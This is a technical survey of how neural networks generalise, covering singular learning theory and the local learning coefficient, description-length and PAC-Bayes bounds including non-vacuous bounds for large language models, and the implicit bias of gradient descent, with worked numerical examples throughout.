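In the example with loss w²(1−w)⁴, the more degenerate minimum, w = 1, is also the flatter one, since the curvature is zero there and 2 at w = 0. In other cases the flatter region is not the more degenerate one. Suppose two regions of parameter space are each a square, with u and v between −1 and 1, and the prior is spread evenly over both. In the first region the loss is 100u², a steep valley with a level floor. In the second it is 0.01(u² + v²), a very shallow bowl.

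The bowl is flatter by the usual measures of curvature. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue is 0.02 and its trace is 0.04, while both are 200 for the valley. But the valley is more degenerate, with an LLC of 1/2 compared with 1 for the bowl. For large n, the integral over the valley is 2·√(π/(100n)) and the integral over the bowl is 100π/n. They are equal at n = 250,000π, or about 785,000 examples.

| Examples | Weight of the valley | Weight of the bowl | Ratio |
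|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0035 | 0.031 | 8.9 to 1 for the bowl |
| 785,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | even |
| 100 million | 0.000035 | 0.0000031 | 11 to 1 for the valley |

The LLC determines which region the posterior favours once there is enough data, but the constants determine it over a long range of smaller sample sizes. The LLC is an exponent that doesn't change when the loss is rescaled, so it is the same whether the loss is multiplied by 100 or by 0.01.

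The region with more posterior weight can have the higher expected error. Weighted by e^(−n·L), the average excess loss in each region is λ/n, which is 1/(2n) in the valley and 1/n in the bowl. With 10,000 examples, the bowl has about 90% of the weight, but its average excess loss is 0.0001, twice the valley's 0.00005. Both amounts are far smaller than the gap between the two ResNet18 solutions of Liu and colleagues.

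### Estimating the coefficient

The definition involves the population loss and a limit, and an experimenter has neither. Furman and Lau note that nobody had calculated the LLC of a deep nonlinear network exactly, so it must be estimated. The method, which Lau and colleagues adapted from Watanabe in 2023, uses the fact that the average excess loss over a posterior is λ divided by the number of examples. If one weakens the influence of the data by a factor β, the average becomes λ/(nβ). Rearranging gives the estimate

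λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n

where Lₙ is the training loss and w* is the trained solution. To obtain the average, the experimenter takes a random walk around w*, a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

1. Record the loss at w*.
2. Add a penalty (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖², which acts like a spring and keeps the walk close to w*.
3. At the current w, compute the slope of the loss on a random batch. Move by s/2 times the vector γ(w* − w) − nβ·(slope), where s is the step size, then add Gaussian noise of variance s to every parameter.
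4. Repeat this thousands of times, discard the early steps, and average the loss over the others.
5. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of 10.9.

The settings can change the answer a good deal. For a quadratic loss with Hessian eigenvalues h, a very long walk with tiny steps gives half the sum of h/(h + γ/(nβ)). This is exactly half the soft rank of Shoham and colleagues, with γ/(nβ) in place of the weight decay. A strong spring therefore hides directions of low curvature. The valley and the bowl, without the walls of their squares, give the following average estimates for 10,000 examples and full-batch slopes:

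| Settings | Valley (true value 0.5) | Bowl (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, tiny steps, very long walk | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| γ = 100, tiny steps, very long walk | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| γ = 1, s = 0.00001, 2,500 steps with the first 750 discarded | 1.09 | 0.29 |

The estimates in the second and third rows rank the two minima in the wrong order. In the third, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley, so the walk spreads too widely. Doubling the step size would make it diverge. The same steps are so small relative to the width of the bowl that 2,500 of them barely explore it. No single step size suits both minima unless the walk is much longer. If w* is not really a minimum, the walk can also drift to lower losses and produce a negative estimate, which must be wrong because a true LLC is never negative.

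Random batches remove the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling, so in one of several tests Furman and Lau compared the method with a slower one that uses all the data at every step and corrects for the step size. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two methods agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Both could still share an error, for example if their walks were too short to explore a wide direction.

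They also tested deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices, because Aoyagi (2024) had derived their coefficient exactly. The estimates matched the theory for networks of up to 100 million parameters. However, Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all perfect solutions, and Furman and Lau sampled around a randomly chosen one. They expected its LLC to be similar but could not be certain. Success on linear networks is also limited evidence that the same settings work for nonlinear ones. Rescaling ReLU layers leaves the true LLC unchanged but changes the estimate unless the experimenter also rescales the steps for each parameter.

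### What the theorem does not cover

The λ/n formula gives the error of a prediction averaged over the posterior, not the error of one trained network. In the example with loss w²(1−w)⁴, a network exactly at w = 0 or w = 1 makes no avoidable error on data from the training source. λ/n differs between the two points only because the posterior spreads differently around them.

This matters for question (a) because, given enough examples, the term n·L* eliminates the solutions that do worse on fresh data from the same source, whatever their LLC. With fewer examples, the posterior weights solutions largely by volume, and the theorem does not guarantee that the better solution has the larger volume. In the discussion of Skalse's criticism described below, Murfet said that explaining ordinary test error with the theory would still require evidence that the large-n limit is appropriate in practice,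 a link between the posterior and SGD, and a check of the technical assumptions. The expected loss of a single setting drawn from the posterior also depends on a second quantity, the singular fluctuation.

For question (b), the LLC carries no information about a changed source, since its definition involves only the training source. In the earlier example with two matching features, the LLC is 1/2 at every point on the line w1 + w2 = 1, whether the solution stays perfect or fails badly once the features separate. Another model shows that degeneracy can favour the wrong answer. Let the correct answer be x1, let x2 equal x1 throughout training, and let the model predict

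x1 + w(1−w)²·x1 + w·(x2 − x1)

The last term vanishes in training, so the training loss is w²(1−w)⁴ if x1 has variance one. With 10,000 examples, the posterior again puts ten times as much weight around w = 1 as around w = 0. But if the features become independent, the model at w = 1 has a mean squared error of 2 because it predicts x2, while the model at w = 0 predicts x1 and still has zero error. Replacing w by 1 − w in the last term alone would make the degenerate solution the one that generalises, without changing the training loss or any LLC.

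### A guarantee without a posterior

In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) observe that the evidence linking the LLC to the generalisation of ordinarily trained networks had been only empirical. They prove two results that do not require Bayesian averaging.

The first is that, for an analytic loss, the rank of the Hessian at any local minimum of the population loss is at most 2λ. The rank is the number of directions with non-zero curvature. If it is r, the loss can be written in suitable coordinates as u1² + … + ur² plus a remainder that depends only on the other coordinates and has no second-order part. The squares alone would give an LLC of r/2. The remainder can't lower the loss, so it can't increase the low-loss volume, and the LLC is therefore at least r/2. It is exactly r/2 for the valley and the bowl, which have ranks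 of 1 and 2. At w = 1 in the one-parameter example, the rank is zero but 2λ is 1/2, because the loss rises at fourth order, which affects the LLC but not the Hessian.

The second result concerns a covering number. This is the smallest number of loss functions needed to come within a distance τ of every loss function that the model can produce near a given solution. Muta and Imaizumi bound it by

(1 + 2L/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ)

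where δ is the radius of the neighbourhood and L and C are constants of the problem. The bound holds only for τ above Cδ². A standard argument converts it into a limit on the population loss of any parameter setting in the neighbourhood:

population loss ≤ training loss + 96·√(2λLB/n) + C′δ² + η

Here B is the largest loss in the neighbourhood and C′ is another constant. The limit fails with probability at most exp(−nη²/(2B²)). Its assumptions are:

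- The model can represent the best possible predictor, and the loss is analytic.
- The gradient at a perfect solution varies between examples by no more than a constant times the Hessian, which is true of losses that are negative log-probabilities.
- The trained parameters lie within δ of a solution that is perfect on the whole training source.

The last assumption removes much of the problem, because it requires training to have already reached the neighbourhood of a good solution. The term C′δ² stays the same however many examples there are. The constant 96 is so large that, with λ = 7 and L = B = 1, the square-root term falls to 0.1 only at about 12.9 million examples.

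The bound also gives no reason to prefer the LLC to the Hessian rank. The exponent in the proof is initially the rank, which Muta and Imaizumi replace with 2λ using their first result. Keeping the rank would give a bound at least as tight.

An example from Muta and Imaizumi shows a limit to the LLC's invariance. The model predicts UVx, where U is a 10-by-2 matrix and V is a 2-by-3 matrix, and the correct answer is the first entry of x followed by nine zeros. They calculate LLCs of 7, 10.5 and 7 for three perfect solutions. U and V have the same product in all three, so the solutions give identical answers to every input. The LLC stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates, but like sharpness, it can differ between parameters that represent the same function.

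They also estimated LLCs for small nonlinear networks that output zero. With GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the number of large Hessian eigenvalues was at most about twice the estimated LLC. With ReLU units, which are not analytic, the results did not clearly support the theorem.

### Whether a low coefficient means a simple function

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts the theorems but denies that they explain why networks generalise. They connect posterior weight with the LLC. An explanation also needs a connection between a low LLC and the kind of simple function that suits real problems, and this depends on how the model's parameters map to functions. Skalse illustrates the gap with a polynomial that has 15 parameters:

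f(x) = θ1 + θ2θ3·x + θ4θ5θ6·x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10·x³ + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15·x⁴

The training data are the single point (1, 1), which both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit. Skalse argues that the more complex solutions have a lower LLC because they leave more parameters free to vary, and that the learner will therefore favour them.

The example does not work as stated. If the inputs vary enough to identify the polynomial, the loss near a perfect solution behaves like the sum of the squared errors in its five coefficients. The coefficients share no parameters, so their contributions to the LLC add up. A product of parameters contributes 1/2 whether its correct value is zero or one, so the LLC is 5/2 for the constant 1, for x⁴ and for every other polynomial in the class. The multiplicity breaks the tie in favour of the constant, because it is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴. For the loss on the single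 training point, the LLC is 1/2 at every solution. A commenter in the same discussion suspected that the example was pathological because its symmetries are the same at every parameter setting, whereas a network has some symmetries only at certain settings.

The general objection holds even though the example fails. In the same discussion, Murfet agreed that one can build a model in which the function that looks simpler has the higher LLC. He pointed out that the LLC measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model, not the length of the shortest program for a function. He thought the theory was close to explaining how a model with far too many parameters can generalise at all, but far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Some presentations include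 stronger claims. According to the summary of a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, the theory uses degeneracy to explain why neural networks generalise.

There is an argument that networks do have the missing connection. Suppose a network three units wide generated the data and one four units wide learns from them. The wider network can fit the data best by switching one unit off, which leaves that unit's input weights free to vary, or by splitting one unit's work between two. Data from a narrow network therefore give a wider one more degenerate solutions, as in the tanh example. Skalse thought it likely that low LLCs go with simplicity in neural networks, but objected that the argument assumes small networks describe the world well, and that this assumption is what explains the generalisation.

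Foré defends the theory against another criticism, that it leaves out the prior and the map from parameters to functions. The LLC depends on both, and on the true distribution, so in that sense the theory takes them into account. But a general theorem about λ does not give the value of λ for a particular network and task, and Murfet could name exact results or bounds for only a few simple kinds of network.

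### How much data the theory needs

Skalse also argues that classical theory already explains generalisation with unlimited data, so a theory of that limit misses the interesting case. A related doubt is that, even if the posterior eventually concentrates at the most singular points, where several valleys of perfect solutions cross, it may do so extremely slowly. For example, the perfect solutions of the loss a²b², with a and b between −1 and 1, form a cross with the highest multiplicity at the centre. The centre eventually dominates, but among the parameters with loss below 1/n, where n is the number of examples, the share within 0.1 of the centre along both axes is 18% for 10,000 examples and 55% for 100 million.

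Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the vast number of parameters in networks makes the problem much worse. Watanabe's expansion holds the number of parameters fixed while n grows, and in the worst case it becomes accurate only when n is exponential in that number. Suppose a model has 100 parameters between −1 and 1, and its loss is 0.1·u1² + 0.01·u2² + 0.001·u3² and so on, each coefficient a tenth of the one before. The true LLC is 50. With 10,000 examples, the data barely constrain any parameter after the fourth, and n times the average excess loss is only about 1.8. The expansion becomes accurate only when n is well above 10^100, so at realistic data sizes the model's excess loss is far lower than its LLC implies.

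Vaintrob's other objection is that a small change to the loss can remove exact degeneracy. The loss w⁴ has an LLC of 1/4. Adding 0.0001·w² changes the LLC to 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. But with 10,000 examples, n times the average excess loss is still about 0.25, and it approaches 0.5 only when n is far above 100 million. Any small imperfection in the match between network and task can add such a term. A calculation based on an idealised, degenerate loss may then describe the network well at one data size and badly at another, and one can't detect this change from the theorem alone.

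Vaintrob gives two cases where he thinks the predictions fail. In the first, a network learns modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Mean-field theory, a different approximation from physics, predicts the network's free energy, and the prediction matches experiments. The leading term behaves like a fixed number of degrees of freedom per neuron. That number comes from a numerical integral, whereas a true learning coefficient must be rational. In the second, a model factorises a large weight matrix into two smaller ones. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it acts in different directions, and in real networks they mostly decline gradually as a power law. The theory requires some of them to be exactly zero and the rest to be well above zero. He reports that setting the small ones to zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

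Vaintrob still regards λ̂ as a useful thermodynamic quantity, a kind of heat capacity, which shows how the low-loss volume changes at a particular amount of data. He objects to reading it as the exponent of a singularity, because in both cases the estimate does not approach the limit the theory predicts.

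## The view that the shortest description generalises best

A theorem bounds the gap between a single trained network's training error and its true error in terms of the number of bits needed to describe the network. It holds at any sample size and requires no assumptions about the loss landscape. It is also simpler than the λ/n formula of singular learning theory, which describes an average over the posterior and needs a lot of data to be accurate.

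### A guarantee from counting bits

Choose, before seeing any data, a code that gives every model its own string of bits. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader knows where each one ends. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, review Kraft's inequality, the property of such codes that matters here. If model h has a codeword of C(h) bits, the sum of 2^(−C(h)) over all models is at most 1. The Occam bound follows in three steps:

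1. Take one model, chosen without looking at the sample. Its training error is an average over n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).
2. Allow model h a chance of failure of δ·2^(−C(h)), and choose t so that e^(−2nt²) equals this allowance.
3. Add up the allowances. The chance that any model at all exceeds its own t is at most their sum, which by Kraft's inequality is at most δ.

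Solving for t gives a bound that, with probability at least 1 − δ, holds for every model at once, including whichever one training selects:

true error ≤ training error + √((C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model described in 10,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.26. At 100,000 bits the limit is 0.83, which barely constrains an error rate. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network has 1.65 million parameters, and writing them out at 32 bits each gives a limit of 19.

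Among solutions with equal training error, the bound is lowest for the one with the shortest codeword. The bound can also distinguish true labels from random ones, which measures based only on the architecture cannot do. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. Short codewords can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings, so a network that fits random labels almost certainly needs a codeword of about 166,000 bits or more, which puts its bound above 1. A network that fits the true labels may have a much shorter description, but that description must be found before it can lower the bound.

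The first step fails if the code depends on the sample. Suppose an engineer trains a network on random labels and then gives it the one-bit codeword 0. The formula then gives a gap of at most 0.006, although the network gets 90% of new images wrong. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the whole decoder independently of the sample, including a frozen base model and the rules for decompression. Only a small set of additional weights then needs a codeword. Engineers may still try several codes and keep the best if they add the bits needed to identify it to the description length, which is ten bits for one of 1,024 codes fixed in advance.

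### PAC-Bayes bounds and flat regions

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single model with a probability distribution Q over parameters, which may depend on the data. The prior P, another distribution over parameters, must not. In a common form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

The two averages are the errors of a predictor that draws its parameters at random from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on parameters that P gave little probability. The last term allows for the small chance that the sample is unrepresentative. If Q puts all its weight on one model with prior probability 2^(−C), the divergence is C·ln 2, as in the Occam bound.

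A flat region lowers the penalty because Q can be broad there. Suppose P gives each of 1,000 weights a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training leaves every weight at 1 or −1. Let Q add normal noise of standard deviation s to each trained weight. Each weight then contributes ln(1/s) + s²/2 to the divergence. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.15 for s = 0.1 and 0.21 for s = 0.01. Q can use s = 0.1 at a flat minimum because that much noise barely raises the training error, but at a sharp minimum it would raise the error so much that Q has to be narrower. The ratio ‖w‖²/ρ² in the theorem behind SAM comes from the same kind of divergence, between a normal distribution centred on the trained weights and one centred on zero.

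The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues does not invalidate these guarantees. In the two-weight model a·b·x, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so an Occam bound for either setting applies to both, and one can use the lower of the two bounds. The function computed by a sharp setting needs a long description only if no setting with a shorter description computes the same function.

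For a long time, generalisation bounds for deep networks were vacuous, meaning no better than the error of random guessing. Langford and Caruana (2001) computed useful PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units by measuring how sensitive the weights were to noise. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite, 2017) extended the idea by minimising the bound directly, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for classifiers with millions of parameters trained on only tens of thousands of examples. These bounds apply to networks whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution, not to the single network that ordinary SGD returns.

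### Bounds for language models

Language models present two further difficulties. Their usual loss has no upper limit, and the tokens (words or word fragments) within a document are not independent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) limited the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over the vocabulary. With 50,257 possible tokens and α = 0.01, for example, the loss on a token cannot exceed 22.3 bits. They also counted whole documents, rather than tokens, as the independent examples.

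SubLoRA, a restricted way of training GPT-2, keeps the model's description short. It keeps the random starting weights, which a seed can reproduce, and learns a short vector that a fixed random matrix expands into low-rank changes to the weight matrices. The description therefore has to encode only that vector and a few settings. The resulting bound on the loss for new text was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, but the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

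In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as examples. Their proof uses martingale theory, which allows each token to depend on those before it. Because the bound divides the length of the model's code by the number of examples, counting billions of tokens allowed a much longer code, and rounding the weights of an ordinary trained model shortened the code enough.

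| Model | Examples counted | Compression | Bound, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Documents | SubLoRA | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Tokens | Rounded weights | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | Tokens | Rounded weights | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Tokens | 2 bits per weight | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Tokens | 2 bits per weight | 4.51 | 14.97 |
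| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Tokens | 2 bits per weight | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The token bounds guarantee a lower loss than the best bound for simple word statistics. That bound was 10.5 bits, for a model that uses counts to predict each token from at most a few preceding ones. But the token bounds apply only to new next tokens drawn for contexts already in the dataset. They don't cover new contexts, which question (a) is mostly about.

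The same researchers also found that generalising solutions survive compression better than memorised ones. They trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas and on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences much sooner than the formula-generated ones.

A model with a lower bound can still make worse predictions, however. In the 2023 experiments, the uncompressed GPT-2 had a bound of 70.76 bits and a validation loss of 4.35, while the SubLoRA version had a bound of 12.12 and a loss of 10.53. A bound is only an upper limit on the loss, and it exceeded the validation loss by 66 bits for the uncompressed model and by less than 2 for the SubLoRA version. The LLaMA2 bounds show the same problem, since they get worse with size although the larger models fit the training text better. Ten times as many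 weights at two bits each make the square-root term about 3.2 times as large.

Finzi and colleagues addressed the effect of size in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). "Compute-optimal" here means that the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 20 tokens each. Their bound depends on the complexity per token, C, which is roughly the model's description length times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens:

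true loss ≤ training loss + C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C

V is the size of the vocabulary, and Σ measures how much the loss varies between tokens. The bound applies to smoothed predictions, with loss measured in natural-log units, each about 1.44 bits. With 20 tokens and four bits per parameter, C is about 0.14. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the added terms come to 2.0 even if Σ is zero. At one bit per parameter, they would come to 0.64. The 2025 bound improves with scale because Σ and the damage from rounding the weights both fall as models grow.

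### Describing the training run

A billion weights trained on ten examples can be described briefly by giving the architecture, the random seed, the training procedure and the ten examples. A code based on the training run can be this short, but a code that rounds the weights still needs at least about one bit per weight.

In the prequential code, the older of these, a sender and a receiver start with identical networks and the same unlabelled inputs. The sender encodes a block of labels using the network's predicted probabilities, both train on those labels, and they continue with the next block. The receiver ends up with all the labels and can therefore reproduce the trained network without receiving any weights. Subtracting the code length of the labels under the final network from the total code length gives the regret, which is roughly the description length of the network itself.

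Yang and colleagues prove that, under a condition they cannot check directly, the expected regret is at least the network's expected description length in a code suited to the training procedure. Across 540 CIFAR-10 networks, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. Each network in the sequence is used to encode labels it has not yet trained on, so the regret already includes losses on fresh data from the same source, which makes the high correlation less surprising.

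Their generalisation theorem for deterministic training adds no support for this view. Its bound on test error includes a term for the length of the description of how a pool of examples is split into training and test sets. That term alone is large enough to allow a test error of 100%, whatever the regret.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a much shorter code for language models. The prequential code pays for every unpredictable detail of the training text, even if the model learns nothing from it. Their method trains a student model on text that the student itself generates and a teacher selects:

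1. The student generates a series of candidate batches from a shared random seed.
2. The teacher, which has trained on real data, accepts one by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random sample from the teacher's own distribution.
3. The code records the position of that batch in the series. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, so it costs little when the two models nearly agree.
4. The student trains on the batch, and the process repeats.

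The receiver can regenerate every accepted batch from the seed and the recorded positions, so it can rebuild the student without the teacher. The teacher is therefore allowed to depend on the training data.

For compute-optimal language models, the code needed about one bit per parameter. When Qiu and colleagues compared models at the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. Their bounds for models of up to billions of parameters improved with size, and were better than those from an idealised four-bit code that assumed rounding lost no accuracy. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, as expected if the model begins to memorise.

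Whether description length favours larger or smaller models therefore depends on the compressor. The shortest possible description is uncomputable, so a model with a long code may have a shorter one that nobody has found. The new code also describes the student, not the teacher or an ordinarily trained model. Encoding a real model this way could take too long to be practical, so Qiu and colleagues calculated the code's length without producing the code.

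### The marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the probability a Bayesian model assigns to the training data, averaged over the prior. Its negative logarithm is the free energy of the whole parameter space. This negative logarithm is also the length of a prequential code whose predictor is a Bayesian learner, because the probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of each example given the earlier ones.

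Statisticians often choose the model with the highest marginal likelihood. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explains that this score balances fit against complexity. A very flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it assigns less to the observed one. The score is also related to the PAC-Bayes bound through the free energy, which is the negative log marginal likelihood when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. The free energy is the minimum, over all distributions Q, of n times the average training loss under Q plus KL(Q‖P).

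Even so, *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, 2022) showed that the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with generalisation, and that using it to tune a model's settings can cause underfitting or overfitting. A simple example shows how ranking models by marginal likelihood can differ from ranking them by generalisation. Two models predict numbers scattered around some mean with variance one. The first gives the mean a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation 1,000, and the second fixes the mean at 0. Suppose the true mean is 0.2, and the first and second halves of a sample of 100 numbers both average exactly 0.2.

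The second model's marginal likelihood is about 1,350 times as high as the first's. But once both are fitted to the sample, the first model predicts a mean very close to 0.2, and its expected loss on the next number is 0.02 lower than the second model's. The first model has the lower marginal likelihood because its vague prior led to bad predictions for the first few numbers, but those errors don't affect its loss on the next one.

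One reply is that the marginal likelihood answers a different question, which is how well a model and its prior predict the whole dataset from the start. Lotfi's partial remedy is a conditional marginal likelihood, which makes the score more like a held-out test by scoring the later examples given the earlier ones. In the example, scoring the second half of the sample after learning from the first favours the better predictor by about 1.9 to 1.

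### Description length and the learning coefficient

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect description length to the LLC, the exponent at which the low-loss volume around a minimum shrinks. They consider a two-part code, which first describes a probability distribution and then uses it to encode the data. They prove that some such code needs only

λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n

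more than an ideal code that knows the true distribution, apart from a term that stays bounded. Here λ is the learning coefficient and m its multiplicity, so this is the same penalty as in Watanabe's free energy.

The proof divides the model's distributions into a grid with a tolerance of about 1/n. Each grid point receives a codeword whose length is minus the logarithm of its share of parameter volume. That share shrinks roughly as n^(−λ) by the volume law, so the codeword is about λ·log n long. Degenerate solutions therefore have short descriptions in a code that the architecture defines, but the theorem doesn't imply that they have short descriptions in any other language.

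To test the connection, Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights of published copies from many stages of each model's training to evenly spaced values, and found the coarsest spacing that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They then compared the number of intervals in that grid with the estimated LLC. For each model, the relationship was close to linear over selected ranges of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit).

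The evidence is weaker than the fit suggests, because both quantities mostly rise during training, and plotting against the number of training steps instead of the LLC gives similar curves. Other kinds of compression agreed less well. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the relationship flattened late in the largest model's training, and removing attention heads gave results too irregular to compare.

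Another problem is that the LLC estimates were only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that the number of bits needed per parameter is about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε), where λ is the LLC, d is the number of parameters and ε is the tolerated rise in loss. For an LLC of 500, 6.9 billion parameters and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter, while every grid in the experiment used at least one bit. The formula also makes the number of bits proportional to the LLC, whereas the experiment fitted straight lines to the number of intervals, which doubles with each additional bit. The experiment supports using the LLC to order the stages of one model's training by compressibility, but it does not confirm the formula.

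### Short descriptions and a changed source

All these guarantees assume that the source of the data stays the same. The Occam bound requires independent examples from one source, and the token bounds require new tokens from the process that produced the training text. None of these bounds limits the error on data from other sources, which is the subject of question (b).

In the example with two matching features, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the training source perfectly, but only (1, 0) stays accurate once the features become independent. Any code that treats the two features alike gives both sets of weights descriptions of equal length. A different code could break the tie correctly by giving (1, 0) the shorter description, or wrongly by giving it to (0, 1). The Occam bound holds equally for either code, and the training data give no reason to choose between them.

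## The view that the training procedure decides

When more than one solution fits the training data perfectly, gradient descent still has to stop at one of them. Some researchers conclude that generalisation depends on which solutions the optimiser reaches from its starting point. Its tendency to reach some equal-loss solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias. On this view, good solutions may be flat, degenerate or have short descriptions, but only as by-products of the route that training took. The two ResNet18 solutions of Liu and colleagues are clear evidence that the route matters, because one generalised much worse only because of where training on the true labels started.

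### Gradient descent from zero

In a linear model with squared error, each step changes the weights by a multiple of the inputs. In the two-feature example, x2 equals x1 throughout training, so both weights always change by the same amount and w1 − w2 keeps its starting value. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while training that starts at (−9.5, 9.5) ends at (−9, 10). Once the features become independent, the error at (−9, 10) is 400 times the error at (0.5, 0.5).

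The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Under gradient descent, weights that start at zero are always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Any two perfect fits differ by a vector at right angles to every training input, so only one perfect fit can be such a sum, and by Pythagoras it has the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent from zero therefore finds this fit, called the least-norm fit.

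The least-norm fit depends on the units of the features. Suppose someone records the second feature in a unit ten times smaller, such as millimetres instead of centimetres, so that x2 = 10·x1. The perfect fits now satisfy w1 + 10·w2 = 1, and the one with the least norm is w1 = 1/101 and w2 = 10/101. The second feature then contributes 10 × 10/101, or about 99%, of the prediction.

| Second feature in training | Least-norm w1 and w2 | Share of prediction from x2 | Error with independent features |
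|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0.1·x1 | 0.990 and 0.099 | 1% | 0.0002 |
| x2 = x1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| x2 = 10·x1 | 0.0099 and 0.099 | 99% | 1.96 |

The procedure and the information in the data are the same in all three rows. The encoding determines which solution the procedure reaches, and the error varies by a factor of 10,000. If the features had matched only by chance in a small sample, the same errors would appear on fresh data from the training source.

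Changing the unit of x2 only stretches the parameter space, so the LLC is the same at every perfect fit in all three rows. The LLC therefore cannot be used to predict which perfect fit gradient descent will find.

### The widest margin

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)). Here m is an example's margin, which is its label (1 or −1) times the model's score, so a positive margin means a correct answer. If some weights classify every example correctly, doubling them doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. The weights grow for as long as training continues, but their direction settles.

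Once margins are large, the slope of the loss on an example with margin m is about e^(−m), so the examples closest to the boundary determine the direction in which the weights move. The slope at a margin of 10 is about 22,000 times as large as at a margin of 20. The weights therefore turn towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved this for linear classifiers. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) cites their result with several later ones on margins, and contrasts them with the tendency towards small weights under squared loss.

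The encoding matters here too. If x1 is 1 or −1, the label equals x1, and x2 = 10·x1, then the maximum-margin classifier again gets 99% of its score from x2. Once the features are independent, its prediction matches the sign of x2 whenever the two features have opposite signs, so it is wrong on half of all inputs.

The starting point matters less than under squared error, at least in the long run. When x2 = x1, the difference w1 − w2 still never changes, but the sum of the weights grows until the difference is negligible by comparison. Levine cites a similar result for a one-dimensional version of the coin game, where an agent can learn either to move right or to go to the coin. For linear policies, the encoding determines which one it learns, whatever the initial weights. The starting point can still matter in a finite run. From (−9.5, 9.5), with a learning rate of 1, the weights take about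 89 million steps to reach (0, 19), where the classifier still relies entirely on x2. Levine lists the question as open for nonlinear networks of finite width, even at a width of two.

### Steps too large for a sharp minimum

Step size also limits where training can settle. In a valley with loss ½hw², one step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. The distance to the bottom shrinks only if the curvature h is below 2/η, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. In the two-weight model a·b·x, the minima (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) have curvatures of 4 and 8.5 in their steepest directions, so gradient descent can settle at either. At (10, 0.1) the curvature is 200, and any small error grows with each step. All three settings compute the same function, so the step size here selects for flatness without affecting generalisation.

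Training on random batches tightens the limit. Suppose the training set has two examples, one whose loss is always zero and one with curvature 2h, so that the average curvature is h. If each step uses one example at random, w either stays the same or is multiplied by 1 − 2ηh. The average of w² then shrinks only if h is below 1/η, half the previous limit. Halving the batch size also lowers the bound that Deng and Pang proved for sharpness-aware minimisation, by about 21%, and doubling the learning rate lowers it by about 37%.

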